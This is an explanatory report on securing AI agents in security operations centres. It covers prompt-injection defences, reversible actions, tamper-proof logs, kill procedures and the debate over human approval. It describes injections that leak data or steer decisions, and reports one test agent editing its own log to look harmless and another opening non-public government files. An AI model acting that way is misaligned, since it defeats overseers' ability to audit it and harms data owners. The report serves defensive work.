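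The pattern still lets an attacker influence the content of an answer. An injection could make the quarantined model copy confidential notes into a reply, which the planner then sends. One remedy is to label all data and have ordinary software check the labels before the system sends anything out. Under the usual rule, data derived from several sources counts as untrusted if any source is untrusted, and as secret if any source is secret.

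Labels that follow only the data miss attacks that influence which steps of the plan run. If the plan closes an alert whenever the quarantined model answers "harmless", an attacker who can get that answer can close the alert without adding any commands. Separation therefore protects an agent's tools much better than it protects a triage decision.

Some tasks don't fit the pattern. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner can't work out the steps when they are in the untrusted material. For example, a supplier may email six instructions for fixing a flaw in its product. If the planner reads the email, it loses its protection, and if it doesn't, the task can't continue.

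This is one reason such designs complete fewer benchmark tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that label-based defences have reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30 per cent. They consider that comparison unfair, because an unprotected agent normally needs a person to approve every consequential action. A protected agent needs approval only for actions its labels can't show to be safe.

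The researchers' own agent has access to the labels and rules, so it can take them into account when planning. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, though the researchers counted them only in tests without attacks. The agent can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of each action that follows from it. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a careless endorsement would let the agent carry out all ten tasks in an untrustworthy email.

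### Actions that someone can undo

Before each change, the harness can save the current settings and prepare a command to restore them. It can also make the change temporary, for example by lifting a block on an address after an hour unless an analyst extends it. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a response system that begins with dry runs, which only record what it would have done, and provides a way to roll back actions.

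It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) sorts a SOC agent's actions into three tiers. Quarantining an inbox counts as reversible and happens automatically once a second agent has checked the reasoning. Disconnecting a machine is in the top tier, with "irreversible" actions that need an analyst's approval. That label makes sense even if a technician can reconnect the machine in minutes, because a shop, for example, can't recover the sales it lost in the meantime. The team should judge reversibility by an action's consequences, and should time a real reconnection instead of assuming it will be quick.

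### Logs and stopping

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends keeping a linked record of the task, the permissions in force, the material the agent read, its tool requests, the authorisation decisions and the final actions. For each decision, the record should include the policy version that applied. Otherwise, investigators may be able to tell what an agent did but not why the software allowed it.

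The log needs a separate entry for the outcome of each action. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) gives the example of an approved action that fails because of a firewall error. If the log records only "approved", the SOC may believe it has contained an attacker who is still connected.

Logs can also lose entries without anyone noticing. Jing's log lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. A SOC would have the most agents running during a major incident, which is when it most needs the records. The SOC can test for this by having many agents write a known number of entries and counting how many arrive. The agents must not be able to alter the log, since one in the AI Security Institute's tests edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless.

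Somebody also has to notice what is in the log. Goli contrasts two incidents from 2026. In one, the AI Security Institute's monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test, and staff contained the problem within an hour. In the other, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round the restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, did not learn of this until 10 September.

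Switching off the model is not enough to stop an agent, because its credentials still work and other software may still have its requests queued. Goli recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions.

### Widening autonomy and retesting

The Australian Signals Directorate advises widening an agent's autonomy gradually. A security operations centre (SOC) might start by having the agent only propose which machines to isolate, and compare its proposals with analysts' decisions. Next, each proposal would need an analyst's approval. The agent could then isolate ordinary laptops by itself during office hours, and eventually at night too.

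The team should decide in advance what evidence it needs before each step towards autonomy. For example, if 149 randomly chosen proposals from the model contained no mistakes, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 2 per cent. Autonomy should also be easy to withdraw. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

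A new model has to perform well in tests before it is given this autonomy. Policy text that slightly helped GPT-5.2 made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse, so a SOC that switched from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without testing could have had much worse results than it expected. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports similar advice from technology executives. The joint guidance also recommends evaluating agents when their tools and access change.

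The team can keep a fixed set of old alerts, forbidden requests and impossible tasks to test the model. Providers sometimes change a service without renaming the model, so it makes sense to run a small part of the set every day. The policy check gives the same decision on a request whichever model made it. However, a new model may make more forbidden requests or abandon a task more often after a refusal, and either would affect how much useful work gets done.

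### The dispute over human approval

Government agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, but critics say this doesn't work in practice. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that organisations will soon deploy thousands of agents, and that human approval isn't always advisable. If 1,000 agents each make one request an hour and each review takes a minute, the organisation needs about 17 people doing nothing else. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* adds that people who see too many requests stop reading them, so their approval is no longer a meaningful control.

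Anthropic has published the most direct evidence. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence, but the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

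Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise these results, since customers get more out of its agents when the agents don't stop to ask. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose from a mistake. Analysts protecting their own network would probably be more careful, although the study didn't measure how much. The automatic check has its own weakness, because an attacker can study it. In a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a safety company, it initially missed 12 per cent of synthetic attacks, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

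Yan's experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of the excessive ones. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in that group did. Excluding that call, the figure is about 32 per cent, and some people let the assistant read private messages or bank transactions.

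Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. They might have been expected to do better, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent among those who approved everything individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. (Yan later recruited extra people only for this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.)

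An agent's requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

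Fewer and clearer approval requests should therefore help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that allowing actions automatically inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's approval requests by 84 per cent. It also describes systems that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may be unrelated to safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

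*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that combines these ideas. Fixed rules first block anything forbidden, then allow anything low-risk, and a person decides the rest. The agencies and their critics could both accept this, since the critics' evidence concerns routine requests and the agencies' advice concerns high-impact ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The agencies' advice assumes that experienced analysts are good at reviewing a few serious requests a day, but neither experiment tested this.

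### An agent that proposes 200 isolations a day

Suppose an agent proposes isolating 190 laptops and 10 servers every day, and 2 per cent of its proposals are wrong. The SOC lets it isolate laptops immediately but requires an analyst's approval for servers. The agent then cuts off about four laptops a day by mistake, and an analyst receives one mistaken server proposal every five days.

Disconnecting a laptop by mistake does little harm if it is reconnected quickly. At half an hour per mistake, the whole company loses about two hours of work a day. But the owners of the other 186 laptops will also complain, and the helpdesk can't reconnect a laptop just because its owner wants it back. Technicians have to examine all 190, so the SOC needs a way to find the likely mistakes early. It could phone the owners and move laptops with an innocent explanation, such as a newly installed backup program,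 to the front of the queue.

The agent also needs an hourly limit on its actions. If it suddenly tries to isolate 2,000 laptops, either a serious attack is under way or the agent is faulty, and a person should find out which before the whole company goes offline.

Servers are harder. In five days, the agent makes 50 server proposals, of which 49 are right. The SOC delays all 49 for a chance to catch the other one. The earlier formula weighed *D*, the cost of a delay, against *W*, the cost of a wrong isolation, but assumed that analysts never isolate a healthy machine. If a share *e* of the proposals is wrong and the analyst catches only a share *c* of those, but never rejects a correct one, approval is worthwhile when

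*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *D*.

The table gives the number of times more costly a wrong isolation must be than a delay for approval to be worthwhile.

| Share of server proposals that are wrong | Analyst catches every error | Analyst catches half | Analyst catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 98 | 360 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 66 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 7 |

For example, wrongly isolating a shop's order server might cost $50,000 in lost sales. With a 2 per cent error rate and an analyst who makes no mistakes, requiring approval is worthwhile only if the average delay costs less than about $1,020. If an attacker who stays connected for the extra 38 minutes from the earlier example might do $1 million of damage, the delay costs more than the errors it prevents once the chance of that damage is above roughly 1 in 1,000. The chance could easily be higher than that for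 a server that an attacker really has entered.

This doesn't mean the agent should isolate every server by itself. The 2 per cent is an average, and the agent may be wrong about servers more often than about laptops, because a server sending large amounts of data at night may just be making a backup. An attacker could also provoke false proposals, as in the bottom row. Some servers, such as one that shows a plant's operators the pressure in a pump, are dangerous to disconnect however low the error rate is.

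The SOC can also reduce the harm caused by the delay. An analyst on call who answers in five minutes gives the attacker only three extra minutes. Requests that arrive at night may wait for hours, so the SOC may need a different rule then. While a request waits, the harness could block the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses but let customers keep ordering. This may cut off an attacker who controls the server remotely, though it won't stop malicious software that is already encrypting files.

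A good approval request also saves the analyst time. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent justify containment by weighing data security against availability and business continuity, cite log records, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. An analyst can judge a plain statement of consequences, such as "customers can't order until we reconnect this system", faster than a line of commands.

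An analyst who reviews only ten proposals a day may still start approving them by habit if 49 out of 50 are correct. The SOC can measure this by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong proposal that the harness will never carry out. If analysts catch only one in seven of these, requiring approval does little more than slow down the response to real attacks. It would then be better to block the agent from isolating servers where doing so is dangerous, and let it isolate the rest without approval.
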